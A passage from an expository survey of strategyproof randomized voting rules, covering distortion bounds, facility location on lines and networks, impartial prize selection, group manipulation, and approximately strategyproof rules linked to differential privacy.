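2. Another hundred voters each like ten options of their own, with no overlap, and rank x eleventh at a value just below 1.
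3. Option x therefore has a total of about 100, and every other option has about 2.

As in the proof about Condorcet winners, we can average over renamings and so assume that the rule treats all voters alike and all options alike. Its duple parts then include x among their two options with probability 2/1,001. Its unilateral parts draw a voter at random, and x can't have a better chance than any option that voter ranks above it, because the voter would otherwise gain by swapping the two. x therefore wins with probability at most 1/11 if the rule draws one of the hundred, and at most 1/1,001 if it draws anyone else. So x wins less than 1% of the time, and the winner's expected total is at most 2.9 out of 100.

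When voters are honest, the stable-lottery rule achieves a fraction of order 1/√m on this scale too. Protecting against lying therefore raises the distortion from order √m to order m^(2/3).

### Three options, and ballots that show strength of feeling

Part of the loss under strategyproof rules comes from using only rankings. Suppose three voters rank a,b,c and b,c,a and c,a,b. These ballots are symmetric, so they give no reason to favour any option. But the third voter may like a almost as much as c, while the other two care only about their favourites. Then a has a total of nearly 2 and the others have about 1, so an equal lottery secures about 4/3 out of 2, or two thirds. This limit applies even if voters are honest. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen report that the random-pair rule secures two thirds in every election with three voters and three options, so requiring strategyproofness causes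 no further loss there.

With three options and many voters, a uniform draw secures 1/3 of the best total, and random ballot and random pair each secure about 1/2. Better strategyproof rules exist:

| What the rule may use | Best guaranteed fraction |
|---|---|
| The ranking on one randomly drawn ballot | between 0.610 and 0.611 |
| All rankings | between 0.616 and 0.641 |
| The utilities on one randomly drawn ballot | above 0.660 |
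| All utilities | below 0.94 |

The first row's rule picks a voter at random, elects that voter's favourite 49% of the time, and otherwise tosses a coin between their top two. The second row's rule mixes in the random pair rule about 6% of the time.

Using one voter's utilities thus gives better outcomes than using everybody's rankings. The rule that achieves this mixes random ballot with Feige and Tennenholtz's quadratic lottery. The quadratic lottery draws a voter and uses the value α they report for their second choice. It elects their first choice with probability (4 − α²)/6, their second with probability (1 + 2α)/6 and their third with probability (1 − α)²/6. If the voter's true value is u, reporting α gives an expected utility of (4 − α² + u + 2uα)/6, which is highest at α = u. Overstating the second choice's value takes too much probability from the first choice, and understating it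 gives too much to the last. The second choice wins 47% of the time if the drawn voter has u = 0.9 and 17% of the time if they have u = 0, so a compromise is more likely to win when voters value it more.

This doesn't contradict Hylland's theorem, because the quadratic lottery can elect a last choice even when every voter has the same favourite.

The limit of 0.94 comes from an example in which a voter gains by lying about how much she values a candidate. Voters 1 and 2 value b at 1 and c at 0, while voter 3 values c at 1 and b at 0. The three voters value the compromise a at 0.7, 0.8 and 0.8, so total utility is 2.3 for a, 2 for b and 1 for c. A rule that guarantees 94% of the best total must elect a with probability at least 0.54, so voter 1's expected utility is at most 0.838. If voter 1 claims that a is worth almost nothing to her, b has the highest reported total, and the same guarantee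 raises her true expected utility to at least 0.88.

When there are many options, the best achievable fraction is probably well below this limit. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen also show that if voters can value options equally and the options vastly outnumber the voters, the fraction that any strategyproof rule achieves shrinks toward zero, even if the rule uses voters' utilities. They leave open how well such rules do in general.

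### Distances

In the metric model, very few voting rules are strategyproof. Anshelevich and Postl (2015) proved in *Randomized Social Choice Functions Under Metric Preferences* that random ballot has distortion at most 3 − 2/n with n voters.

1. Voter j is at least as close to t(j) as to x. For each of the other n − 1 voters, going to t(j) costs at most as much as going to x and then from x to t(j). So the total distance to t(j) is at most the total distance to x plus (n − 1) × d(x, t(j)).
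2. The distance from x to t(j) is at most d(x, j) + d(j, t(j)), and so at most 2d(j, x).
3. The rule draws each voter with probability 1/n. On average, the extra distance is at most (n − 1)/n times the sum of 2d(j, x) over all voters, which is 2(n − 1)/n times the total distance to x.

Adding the total distance to x gives a factor of 1 + 2(n − 1)/n = 3 − 2/n. The election with 99 voters at one option and one voter halfway to another reaches this value exactly.

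Anshelevich and Postl also show when random ballot does better. If every option that gets any first-place votes gets at least 10% of them, the distortion is at most 2.8. If a committee of n members elects one of them as chair, and each member ranks themselves first, the distortion is at most 2 − 2/n, because every member is at distance zero from their favourite.

With three or more options, no strategyproof rule that uses rankings improves on 3 − 2/n in general. Suppose every voter ranks x first. They may all live at x, with every other option a mile away, so that the lowest total distance is zero. A rule that elects anything else with positive probability then has infinite distortion, so a rule with finite distortion must elect x for certain. By the result that Dutta and colleagues point out, the only strategyproof rules that always elect a unanimous first choice are random dictatorships.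 The result still applies when rankings come from distances, because every profile can arise from some arrangement of points. For example, each voter can be between one and two miles from every option, with higher-ranked options closer, and all other distances can be two miles.

Unequal weights only make a random dictatorship worse, because some voter then has a chance p above 1/n of being picked. If that voter lives halfway between two options and votes for one, while everybody else lives at the other, the distortion is 1 + 2p(n − 1), which is more than the 3 − 2/n for equal weights.

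Elections with two options are an exception. The organisers can elect each option with probability proportional to the square of its number of votes. A vote for an option always raises its chance, so no voter gains by lying. Suppose the better option has v votes and the other has w. Each supporter of the worse option is at least half as far from the better option as the two options are from each other. The distortion is therefore at most 1 + 2vw/(v² + w²), which is never more than 2, and no randomized rule can guarantee a distortion below 2.

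The gap appears even between rules that use only first choices. *Resolving the Optimal Metric Distortion Conjecture* (2020) gives such a rule with distortion at most 3 − 2/m, where m is the number of options, and proves that no such rule can guarantee less. With five options and a million voters, this bound is 2.6, while random ballot's is just below 3. Because the new rule has finite distortion and isn't a random dictatorship, voters must sometimes be able to gain by lying.

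### The price of strategyproofness

The table gives the lowest known distortion for large electorates, with m options and n voters. The second and third columns cover all randomized rules that use rankings.

| How voters compare | Voters are honest | No voter may gain by lying | Random ballot | Fixed dictator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilities with no common scale | m | m | n | no limit |
| Each voter's utilities add up to 1 | order √m | order √(m log m) | order m^(3/2) | order mn |
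| Each voter's utilities run from 0 to 1 | order √m | order m^(2/3) | order m | n |
| Distances, at least three options | between 2.1126 and 2.1248 | 3 − 2/n | 3 − 2/n | 2n − 1 |

Requiring strategyproofness causes no loss in the first row. Ge and colleagues note that the best rule for a large electorate without a common scale is a uniform draw, which is already strategyproof.

When utilities add up to 1, requiring strategyproofness increases distortion only slightly, and randomization keeps most of its advantage over deterministic rules, whose distortion is of order m² even with honest voters. When utilities are instead scaled from 0 to 1, the increase is a factor of order m^(1/6), which is about 3 for 1,000 options if we ignore constants. For distances, strategyproofness removes almost all of randomization's improvement on the deterministic bound of 3. Two voters lose nothing, since random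 ballot has distortion 2, but with twenty voters the distortion is already 2.9.

Strategyproofness worsens outcomes more when the aim is fairness. Ebadian and colleagues measure how badly a rule can neglect large groups of like-minded voters. If voters are honest, some rule keeps this loss to order log m, but every strategyproof rule has a loss of at least order √m.

Still, Plurality Veto, the deterministic rule that guarantees 3, is open to lying too. A deterministic strategyproof rule must either have a fixed dictator or allow at most two possible winners. If only two options can win, the distortion has no limit, because all the voters may care only about a third. Under a dictator, the distortion grows with the number of voters. Suppose there are 100 voters. If the dictator lives halfway between two options and the other 99 voters live at the one the dictator rejects, the distortion is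 199. When utilities add up to 1, the dictator may value all 100 options equally while everyone else cares about only one, and the distortion is then about 9,900. The harmonic rule's guarantee of 22.8 doesn't depend on the number of voters.

A group that wants a strategyproof rule also has to decide whether distances or utilities describe it better. Random ballot is the only kind of strategyproof rule with a good guarantee for distances, but it does very badly on utilities. The harmonic rule sometimes elects an option that nobody likes even when everyone has the same favourite, so its distortion for distances has no limit. If voters are honest, the group doesn't have to choose. *Best of Both Distortion Worlds* describes a rule, Truncated Harmonic, that keeps the distortion for distances at 3 + ε, for any small ε, and the distortion for utilities that add up to 1 at order √m × H/ε.

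## In which settings does chance beat every strategyproof deterministic rule?

The theorems so far assume that voters may hold any ranking, so a strategyproof rule must ensure that no voter gains by lying, whatever their ranking. Organisers often know more than this about what people want, for example that everyone on a street wants the new library close to home, or that every member of a club wants to win its annual prize. A rule then only has to deter lying by people with such preferences, which allows strategyproof rules that Gibbard's theorem excludes. In some of these settings a strategyproof lottery does far better than any strategyproof deterministic rule, and in others it does no better.

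### One facility on a line

Suppose a town can build a library anywhere on a long straight street. Residents report where they live, and each wants the library as close as possible. These preferences are single-peaked, so building at the median report is strategyproof. Procaccia and Tennenholtz (2013) note in *Approximate Mechanism Design without Money* that the median also minimises the residents' total distance, so a lottery can't improve on it. With an odd number of residents, moving the library left of the median takes it further from more than half of them and closer to fewer than half.

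Chance starts to help if the town wants to minimise the greatest distance anyone travels. The best site is then the midpoint between the two outermost residents, but if the town uses the midpoint of the reported locations, residents can gain by exaggerating how far out they live. With residents at 0 and 1, the resident at 1 can move the library from 0.5 to her own location by claiming to live at 2.

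Building the library at the leftmost resident's home is strategyproof, because she gets her favourite site and anyone else who lies can only push it further from their own home. The greatest distance from any resident to the library is then at most twice the optimum.

No deterministic strategyproof rule has a ratio below 2. Suppose one did, and that it built the library at y when the reports are 0 and 1, with y at least 1/2. (If y is less than 1/2, the mirror image of this argument works.) Suppose also that the second resident really lives at y. To keep the ratio below 2, the rule must build strictly between 0 and y when she reports honestly. But she can get the library built at her own home by reporting 1, so the rule is not strategyproof.

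Procaccia and Tennenholtz's lottery chooses the leftmost reported location with probability 1/4, the rightmost with probability 1/4 and their midpoint with probability 1/2. With residents at 0 and 1, the expected distance to the farthest resident is 1/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4. The optimum is 1/2, so the ratio is 3/2.

Residents can't gain by lying. Suppose the resident at 1 claims to live at 1 + δ. The right-hand site moves δ further from her, which adds δ/4 to her average distance. The midpoint moves δ/2 closer, which takes δ/4 off. These changes cancel unless δ is more than 1, in which case the midpoint overshoots her home and she ends up worse off. If she claims to live further left, both sites move away from her. Residents in the middle can only push an outer site outwards, which adds at least as much to their average distance as the shift in the midpoint removes. The two outermost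 residents can't both gain by lying together, since any reduction in one's average distance increases the other's by at least as much.

No strategyproof lottery can guarantee an expected greatest distance below 3/2 times the optimum. With residents at 0 and 1, the library's distances from the two homes add up to at least 1, so one resident, say the one at 1, has an expected distance of at least 1/2. If the reports are instead 0 and 2, the library's expected distance from point 1 must still be at least 1/2, or a resident at 1 would gain by reporting 2. Point 1 is the midpoint of these reports, so the greatest distance is 1 plus the library's distance from point 1. Its expected value is at least 3/2, while the optimum is 1.

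Even the worst site this lottery can pick is within twice the optimum, the same limit that the best deterministic rule guarantees.

Chance also helps when the objective is the square root of the sum of squared distances, which lies between the other two. *Approximately Optimal Mechanisms for Strategyproof Facility Location* (2013) reports that the median has a ratio of √2, or about 1.41, on this measure, and that Feldman and Wilf found a strategyproof lottery with a ratio of about 1.21.

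The median also fails if the street is a loop. Schummer and Vohra proved in 2002 that on a circular road, any deterministic strategyproof rule under which every site can win is a dictatorship. If 99 residents live in one place and the dictator lives a mile away, the total distance is 99 times the optimum. According to *Mechanism Design for Facility Location Problems* (2021), random ballot gives an expected total distance of at most 2 − 2/n times the optimum on any road network, or 1.98 times with 100 residents.

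### Several facilities

Chance matters much more when the town builds two libraries on a straight street and residents use the nearer one. Minimising the total distance is no longer strategyproof. Suppose many residents live at 0, one lives at −1 and one at 1. The best plan is to build at 0 and at one of the outlying homes. If the town would choose −1, the resident at 1 can claim to live at 1.5. The best plan for those reports is to build at 0 and 1.5, which cuts her distance from 1 to 0.5.

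Building at the leftmost and rightmost reports is strategyproof but can make residents travel much farther than necessary. Suppose one resident lives at 0, 98 live at 1 and one lives at 1,000. The rule builds at 0 and 1,000, so the 98 residents travel a distance of 1 each, for a total of 98. Building at 1 and 1,000 would have reduced the total to 1. Jia (2026) explains in *Product Gap Mechanisms for Multi-Facility Location* that for every deterministic strategyproof rule, the worst-case ratio of total travel to the minimum possible grows in proportion to the number of residents.

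Lu, Sun, Wang and Zhu proposed a lottery in 2010 that avoids this. It places one library at a random resident's home and the other at the home of a second resident, drawn with probability proportional to her distance from the first. A resident who exaggerates her distance is more likely to be drawn, but the library then opens at her false address. The ratio is at most 4. In the example, the expected total distance is 3.76, compared with 98 for the deterministic rule. Jia lowers the ratio to about 3.52 by mixing this lottery with one that draws a pair of residents with probability proportional to the distance between them.

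With three libraries, no deterministic strategyproof rule that treats residents alike has a finite ratio, even with only four residents. From 2010 until August 2026, nobody knew whether a lottery could have a ratio that doesn't grow with the population, but two papers then showed that one can. *Anchoring for Truthfulness* (Aziz, Mackenzie and Suzuki, 2026) gives a rule that places one library at a random resident's home, then draws a pair of other residents and places the remaining two libraries at their homes. The chance of drawing each pair is proportional to the product of the two gaps between the three homes. The paper proves a ratio of at most 8 and states that GPT-5.6 Sol discovered the rule and proved the results. Jia's rule draws all three residents at once, with chances again proportional to the product of the gaps, and has a ratio of 6.

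Suppose four residents live at 0, 1, 4 and 7, and three libraries will be placed at their homes. The best plans leave out either 0 or 1 and have a total distance of 1. Jia's rule gives weight 1 × 3 = 3 to the homes 0, 1 and 4, weight 1 × 6 = 6 to 0, 1 and 7, weight 4 × 3 = 12 to 0, 4 and 7, and weight 3 × 3 = 9 to 1, 4 and 7. It picks one of the two best plans 70% of the time, and the expected total distance is 1.6. With four or more libraries, residents can gain by lying under both rules.

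### Fixed candidates on a line

Often a group can choose only among a few fixed options, such as the vacant lots on a street or the candidates on a left–right scale. Electing the median voter's favourite is still strategyproof, but its ratio for total distance is now 3, as Feldman, Fiat and Golomb show in *On Voting and Facility Location* (2015). No deterministic strategyproof rule does better, even if voters report their exact positions.

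This is because a strategyproof rule can't make use of voters' positions when there are only two candidates, a and b. Everyone on a's side of the halfway point wants a to win. If a's chance of winning depended on which position on that side they reported, they would all report the one that helped a most. So the rule can use only the votes, and the two-voter election from the section on honest voters gives the bound of 3.

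Feldman and colleagues' lottery, the spike mechanism, lines up the ballots from left to right by the position of each voter's favourite. It then draws one ballot with fixed odds that are highest in the middle and elects its first choice. If a share s of the ballots name a given candidate or one further left, the winner is that candidate or one further left with probability

- s/(2(1 − s)) if s is at most 1/2,
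- 3/2 − 1/(2s) if s is more than 1/2.

Suppose four candidates, from left to right, have 20%, 20%, 30% and 30% of the votes. The median rule always elects the third. The spike mechanism orders the ballots from left to right by favourite, draws a position in that order using fixed odds, and elects the favourite on the ballot there. This gives the four candidates chances of 12.5%, 20.8%, 45.2% and 21.4%. No voter gains by lying, because the ballots don't affect the odds of each position, and electing the favourite at any fixed position, such as the median, is strategyproof.

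The spike mechanism's formula comes from the elections that are hardest for a lottery. Suppose a share s of the voters live halfway between a and b and vote for b, and everyone else lives at a. If b wins with probability p, the ratio is 1 + 2p(1 − s)/s. This equals 2 exactly when p = s/(2(1 − s)), which is b's chance of winning under the spike mechanism when s is at most 1/2. In the earlier election with 99 voters at a and one halfway, b wins 0.5% of the time and the ratio is 2, compared with 2.98 under random ballot. In the two-voter election, each candidate wins half the time and the ratio is again 2.

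Feldman and colleagues prove that the ratio is at most 2 for any number of candidates. They move voters towards the best candidate, in steps that can't lower the ratio if it is above 2, until at most three candidates have votes. They then check that case directly.

The two-voter election shows that no strategyproof rule can guarantee a distortion below 2 on a line, and neither can any rule that uses only rankings, even with honest voters. Requiring strategyproofness therefore does not worsen the best guarantee there, but in general metric spaces it raises the best distortion from about 2.12 to nearly 3. The proof of that result requires every profile to be possible, and many cannot occur on a line. In a plane, three candidates at the corners of a triangle allow a majority cycle, and no strategyproof rule based on rankings can guarantee a distortion below 7/3.

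### Choosing a winner from among the voters

Suppose the members of a club award a prize to one of themselves. Each member nominates any number of others, and the club wants a winner with many nominations. Members care most about winning, so a rule is strategyproof if no member's nominations affect their own chance of winning. The same problem arises when scientists who apply for grants review one another's proposals.

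*Sum of Us* (Alon, Fischer and colleagues, 2009) shows that no deterministic strategyproof rule can guarantee a winner with any positive fraction of the highest number of nominations. Suppose Ann and Bob nominate each other and nobody else nominates anyone. The rule has to pick one of them, say Ann. If Bob withdraws his nomination, he still can't win, because under a strategyproof rule he can't gain by withdrawing it. The winner then has no nominations, although Bob has one.

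The problem persists even if the club gives prizes to all but one member. Some member, say Zoe, gets no prize when nobody nominates anyone. Suppose the only possible nominations are for Zoe, by the other n − 1 members. Each of them either nominates her or doesn't, so there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ cases, an even number that includes the case with no nominations.

1. The rule always gives out the same number of prizes, so the total number of prizes over all cases is even.
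2. Each member other than Zoe wins in an even number of cases, because cases come in pairs that differ only in whether that member nominates Zoe, which can't affect whether they win.
3. Zoe must therefore also win in an even number of cases.
4. To guarantee any fraction of the nominations, the rule must give Zoe a prize whenever anyone nominates her. That is 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 cases, an odd number, which is a contradiction.

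A simple lottery avoids this. The organisers toss a coin for each member to make them a judge or a candidate, and the candidate with the most nominations from judges wins. Judges can't win and candidates' nominations don't count, so nobody gains by lying. The most popular member is a candidate half the time, and on average half of their nominators are judges, so the winner's expected number of nominations is at least a quarter of the most popular member's. If the club gives several prizes, Alon and colleagues split the members into more groups, and the guarantee approaches the maximum as the number of prizes grows.

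With one prize and a single nomination in the whole club, the partition rule gets exactly a quarter of the maximum in a large club. Fischer and Klimm (2013), in *Optimal Impartial Selection*, raise the guarantee to one half with the permutation mechanism:

1. Put the members in random order. The first member starts as the leader, with a score of zero.
2. For each later member in turn, count the nominations from everyone earlier in the order except the leader.
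3. If this count is at least the leader's score, the new member takes the lead. Her score is her count plus one if the old leader nominated her.
4. The leader at the end wins.

The organisers count the nominations a member makes only once she can no longer win, so those nominations can't affect her own chance. If there is only one nomination in the club, the nominated member wins exactly when the nominator comes earlier in the order, which happens half the time.

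No strategyproof rule can guarantee that the winner's expected number of nominations is more than half the maximum. Suppose Ann and Bob nominate each other. One of them, say Ann, wins with probability at most 1/2. If Ann withdraws her nomination of Bob, a strategyproof rule must leave her chance the same, although she is now the only member with a nomination.

The permutation mechanism does better when the most popular member, x, has many nominations. The winner is the member with the highest score in step 3, which counts only nominations from earlier members. Let q be the highest score among the others, as a share of x's total nominations. Then x wins if more than a share q of her nominators come before her, which has a probability of about 1 − q. Otherwise the winner has at least a share q. The winner's average share is at least (1 − q) + q², which is never below 3/4, and *A Near-Optimal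 Mechanism for Impartial Selection* (2014) proves that the rule comes arbitrarily close to this. If everyone nominates exactly one other member, the guarantee is 2/3, according to *Improved Bounds for Single-Nomination Impartial Selection* (2023).

One drawback is that the organisers have to go through the ballots one member at a time, so they can't keep the nominations anonymous. Under the partition rule, they can count all the judges' nominations together.

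### Single-peaked preferences without distances

The lottery for the greatest distance is strategyproof only if each resident wants to minimize her expected distance from the library. The earlier sections used a stricter standard, which required that no lie help a voter under any utilities that fit her ranking. With residents at 0 and 1, the second resident can report 2 and raise the chance of a library at her door from 1/4 to 1/2. Her expected distance stays at 1/2, but she gains if she can't walk far and cares only about having the library next door.

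Ehlers, Peters and Storcken studied strategyproof randomized rules for single-peaked preferences in 2002. Moulin had characterised the deterministic ones in 1980, and *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) describes them. The deterministic rules that treat voters alike add fixed "phantom" votes to the real ones and elect the median of all the votes. If all the phantoms are at the two ends of the line, the rule elects the favourite at a fixed position from the left, such as the leftmost or the median. Choosing one of these rules at random, as the spike mechanism does, is strategyproof whatever the voters' utilities are.

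When voters are on a line and their number is odd, the median always elects the Condorcet winner, and a lottery can only make that less likely. On a line, chance helps only with goals the median doesn't meet, such as keeping the total distance from voters to the winner low when the candidates are fixed.

### Groups that lie together

The guarantee for club prizes no longer holds if members can cooperate. Alon and colleagues consider rules under which no group can lie in a way that benefits all its members. With 100 members and no nominations, at least two members each have a chance of at most 1/99. If these two nominate each other, at least one of them must not gain, so that member's chance is still at most 1/99. If that member then withdraws the nomination they made, they are the only member nominated, but their chance is still at most 1/99. Picking a member at random, regardless of nominations,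 would give them a chance of 1/100.

Approval voting has a similar problem. Voters approve as many options as they like, and each wants the committee to match their ballot as closely as possible. Electing the options with the most approvals is strategyproof against single voters if the rule breaks ties suitably. In *An impossibility result for strongly group-strategyproof multi-winner approval-based voting*, Caragiannis, LeGrand and colleagues (2024) study a stronger condition, that no group can help one of its members by misreporting without hurting another.

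Suppose one voter approves x and y, a second approves only x, and a third approves only y. Then x and y tie, and the rule elects x. The first voter doesn't mind which wins, so she can drop x from her ballot to help the third, and y wins. Breaking the tie with a coin doesn't prevent this, because the same change raises y's chance from one half to one.

Caragiannis and colleagues prove that every deterministic rule that elects a committee whenever all voters approve exactly its members has this weakness, as long as there are at least six voters and the committee leaves out at least two options. They turn an election with rankings into one with approval ballots. Each voter becomes several copies, one of whom approves only the top option, another the top two, and so on. (For larger committees, they add dummy options that everyone approves, to fill all the seats but one.)

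If a voter in the ranking election could gain by lying to change the winner from a to b, her copies could tell the same lie together. Those who approve b but not a would gain, and the others would be no worse off. An approval rule that resists manipulation by groups would therefore produce a strategyproof ranking rule, which must be a dictatorship by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. But then the dictator's top copy can decide between x and y by approving only one of them. If she approves both, she can lie to help a voter who wants the other one, at no loss to herself, so the approval rule does not resist groups.

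Mixing several deterministic rules that resist manipulation by groups doesn't help either. Each rule sometimes rejects a committee that every voter wants, so the mixture sometimes does too, and its ratio is infinite. The proof doesn't cover lotteries that deter group manipulation only on average.

### When does chance help?

The table compares the best guarantees for n residents or voters. Each figure is the factor by which the result can fall short of the best possible one, so 1 is perfect.

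| Setting | Deterministic rules | Randomized rules |
|---|---|---|
| One site on a line, total distance | 1 | 1 |
| One site on a line, greatest distance | 2 | 1.5 |
| One site on a circular road, total distance | n − 1 | 2 − 2/n |
| Two sites on a line, total distance | order n | 3.52 |
| Three sites on a line, total distance | no limit, if the rule treats residents alike | 6 |
| Fixed candidates on a line, total distance | 3 | 2 |
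| One winner from among the voters | no limit | 2 |
| One winner from among the voters, who may lie in groups | no limit | between n − 1 and n |

Chance helps when strategyproofness forces a deterministic rule to make the same choice in two situations that call for different ones, as in the two-voter election. A lottery can give the right choice some probability in both. The size of the gain depends on how bad a wrong choice can be. When the goal is to minimize the greatest distance, a wrong choice is at most twice as bad as the best one, so a lottery can't improve the outcome much. In a club election, the wrong winner may have no nominations, so the gain has no limit.

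Drawing lots is much less effective at preventing manipulation by groups. Two members who trade nominations can both gain under a lottery if nominations raise a member's chance of winning. A voter who likes x and y equally is just as happy with any lottery between them, so she has no reason to refuse a friend's request to drop one from her ballot.

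## What is gained by accepting almost strategyproof or slightly inefficient rules?

Gibbard's definition of strategyproofness requires that no voter can gain by lying, however small the gain and even if the voter knows every other ballot. Several researchers have asked how much better a rule can be if it relaxes this requirement slightly, or accepts a small chance of electing an option that nobody should want.

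### Lies that gain very little

Birrell and Pass (2011), in *Approximately Strategy-Proof Voting*, start from the idea that people won't bother to lie for a tiny gain. They put every voter's utilities between 0 and 1, and call a rule ε-strategyproof if no lie ever raises a voter's expected utility by more than ε. This doesn't help with deterministic rules, because whenever a lie works, it may replace an option the voter values at almost 0 with one she values at almost 1. A randomized rule, however, can be ε-strategyproof and stay close to any deterministic rule f:

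1. For each option, count how many ballots would have to change before f elected it. The count is 0 for the option that f elects.
2. Give an option with count ℓ the weight 1 − ξℓ, or 0 if that is negative, where ξ = ε/(m(m + 1 + ε)) and m is the number of options.
3. Draw the winner with probabilities proportional to the weights.

One ballot can change each count by at most 1, so it changes each weight by at most ξ and the sum of the weights by at most mξ. The sum is never below 1, because the option that f elects has weight 1. One ballot therefore changes an option's chance of winning by at most (m + 1)ξ/(1 − mξ), which equals ε/m. Over all m options the changes add up to at most ε, so no voter can gain more than ε by lying.

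An option has no chance of winning if at least 1/ξ ballots, roughly m(m + 1)/ε, would have to change for it to win under f. With 100 million voters, three options and ε = 0.001, this threshold is 12,003 ballots. If f is plurality, changing one ballot from the leader to a rival closes the gap by two votes, so a leader who is more than about 24,000 votes ahead is certain to win. The rule is much less decisive in closer elections. If the runner-up trails by 10,000 votes and the third option is far behind, the runner-up has a weight of 0.58 against the leader's 1 and wins 37% of the time.

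The number 12,003 doesn't depend on the size of the electorate, so the rule is useless for small groups. With 1,000 voters, every weight lies between 0.92 and 1, so the rule is almost a uniform draw. To limit possible winners to those within 1% of the ballots, the organisers need ε to be about 1,200/n with n voters. That is 0.012 for 100,000 voters, but more than 1 for 1,000 voters, which gives no protection against manipulation.

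Closeness is measured in ballots because no almost strategyproof rule can elect the same option as f with high probability in every election, unless f is a dictatorship. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, some voter can change the winner under f from x to an option y that she prefers. Suppose the randomized rule agrees with f with probability at least p in every election. Suppose also that the voter's utility is nearly 1 for y and everything she ranks above it, and nearly 0 for all other options. Then her expected utility is at most about 1 − p when she is honest and at least about p when she lies. Lying can gain her at most ε, so p can't exceed (1 + ε)/2, which is barely more than one half.

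### What a small ε leaves in place

A rule that stays close to plurality can't make ε arbitrarily small either. Suppose 40% of voters rank a first, 30% rank b first, and 30% rank c first, b second and a last. Neither b nor c can win under plurality unless at least 5% of the ballots change, so a rule that only elects options that could win if at most 4% of ballots changed must elect a for certain. If all of c's supporters put b first instead, b, which they prefer to a, leads by 60% to 40% and must win for certain.

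If c's supporters switch one at a time, the chance of a falls from 1 to 0 in 0.3n steps, so at least one step lowers it by 1/(0.3n) or more. The probability of c is always 0, so the voter who makes that switch raises b's chance by the same amount. If she values b almost as much as c, she gains at least about 3.3/n. For such rules, ε must therefore be at least of order 1/n, which is the order the construction achieves.

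Birrell and Pass make the stronger claim that any rule with ε below 1/(nm³) must be one of Gibbard's mixtures of unilateral and duple rules. This is incorrect, because a rule that uses plurality with probability ε and random ballot otherwise isn't such a mixture, yet no voter can gain more than ε by lying, however small ε is. Their proof covers only voters with evenly spaced utilities, while Gibbard's theorem needs a guarantee for all utilities.

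The example with c's supporters also shows that the relaxation does little to prevent the most familiar kind of manipulation, voting for the lesser evil. Each supporter gains only a little by voting for b instead of c, but together they change the winner from a to b with certainty. An honest ballot in a national election also has a tiny effect, yet people still vote. Someone already at the polling station can tick b as easily as c, so a small ε seems unlikely to keep her honest.

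In principle, Birrell and Pass can limit the combined gain of any group of t voters to ε, but the distance from f then grows with t². In the election with 100 million voters, with protection against single voters only, the winner can be any candidate f would elect after changes to at most 12,003 ballots. Protection against groups of ten raises that number to 1.2 million, and protection against groups of 100 raises it to 120 million, more than the whole electorate.

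### The link with differential privacy

Birrell and Pass adapted their construction from research on privacy. A procedure that publishes statistics about people is differentially private if changing one person's data changes the probability of every possible result by at most a fixed factor close to 1. Nobody can then learn much about that person from the result.

If the data are ballots and the result is the winner, the same property limits the gain from lying. When changing one ballot can raise any option's chance of winning by a factor of at most 1 + ε, lying can raise a voter's expected utility by at most that factor. Since expected utility is at most 1, the gain is at most ε.

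The standard way to achieve this is the exponential mechanism, which Frank McSherry and Kunal Talwar proposed in 2007. In the voting version, an option that is ℓ ballots away gets the weight e^(−ξℓ), with ξ = ½ ln(1 + ε). Changing one ballot changes each weight, and therefore their sum, by at most a factor of e^ξ. An option's chance then changes by at most a factor of e^(2ξ) = 1 + ε.

This version is better in close elections. With ε = 0.001 and a runner-up who trails by 10,000 votes, the runner-up wins about 8% of the time instead of 37%. The drawback is that every option that could win under f always has some chance, although that chance quickly becomes negligible as the option gets further from winning. With ε = 0.005, three options and 100 million voters, the probability of choosing an option that would need more than 5,000 ballots to change to win under f is below 1 in 100,000.

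Privacy leaves voters little reason to lie only because it ensures that each ballot, honest or not, has almost no effect on the outcome. A voter who gains at most 0.001 by lying may also lose at most 0.001 by voting carelessly. The next step is to add something that makes honesty strictly better.

### Punishing lies

Leung, Lui and Pass (2014), in *Voting with Coarse Beliefs*, describe adding a "punishing" rule to an ε-strategyproof one. The organisers use the ε-strategyproof rule most of the time, but with a small probability q they switch to the punishing rule, the Borda-proportional rule, under which every lie makes the voter strictly worse off. They trace this approach to Birrell and Pass, and note that Nissim, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz explored a variant for collective decisions more generally.

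Under the punishing rule, swapping two neighbouring options on a ballot always shifts a probability of 2/(nm(m − 1)) from one to the other. If a voter's utilities for any two options differ by at least g, every lie therefore lowers her expected utility by at least 2g/(nm(m − 1)). With three options, that is g/(3n). Suppose there are three options and 1,000 voters, g is 0.1, and no lie raises a voter's expected utility by more than one millionth under the main rule. A lie lowers it by at least 1/30,000 under the punishing rule, so using that rule 3% of the time is enough to ensure that every lie leaves the voter worse off.

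The mixture is then exactly strategyproof for these voters. This doesn't contradict Gibbard's theorem, because Gibbard required that no lie help a voter under any utilities that fit her ranking. A voter who values two options almost equally risks almost nothing by swapping them and can still gain.

Punishment also doesn't work for the rules that imitate plurality. If the c,b,a voter who gains about 3.3/n by voting for b values c, b and a at 1, 0.9 and 0, that gain is worth 3/n to her. Under the punishing rule she loses only 0.1/(3n) by lying, which is 90 times less. To deter her, the organisers would have to use the punishing rule about 99% of the time, and the result would no longer resemble plurality. Mixing works only if the gain from lying is already far smaller than 1/n, and Leung and colleagues assume a gain well below 1/n².

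### What voters believe about one another

One way to make the gain that small is to stop assuming that voters know all the other ballots. In a large election, a voter has at best a rough idea of how popular each ranking is. Leung and colleagues model this by assuming that she treats the other voters' rankings as independent draws from a single distribution. A rule is strategyproof for a set of such beliefs if no voter with a belief in that set expects to gain by lying.

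If the set of beliefs contains every possible distribution, almost nothing changes. Andrew McLennan proved in 2011 that a rule that treats voters alike and is ex post efficient must then be random ballot. In *Stronger Impossibility Results for Strategy-Proof Voting with i.i.d. Beliefs* (2015), Leung, Lui and Pass replace efficiency with a much weaker condition: for each option, there must be at least one profile where every voter ranks it first and it wins with probability at least 1 − ε. Even so, every option's chance of winning must stay within a constant multiple of ε of its chance under random ballot, and the constant doesn't grow with the number of voters.

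The reason is Gibbard's condition that swapping two neighbouring options on a ballot must not change a third option's chance of winning. If voters act on their beliefs about how others vote, only the expected change has to be zero. But this expected change is a polynomial in the probabilities of the rankings, with one term for each way of dividing the other voters among the rankings. The polynomial must be zero for every distribution, which forces all its coefficients to be zero, so the change must be zero in every profile.

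Leung and colleagues therefore consider only coarse beliefs, in which every probability is a multiple of some step, such as 1%, on the grounds that people don't think in finer terms. The smaller the step, the larger the number of voters has to be.

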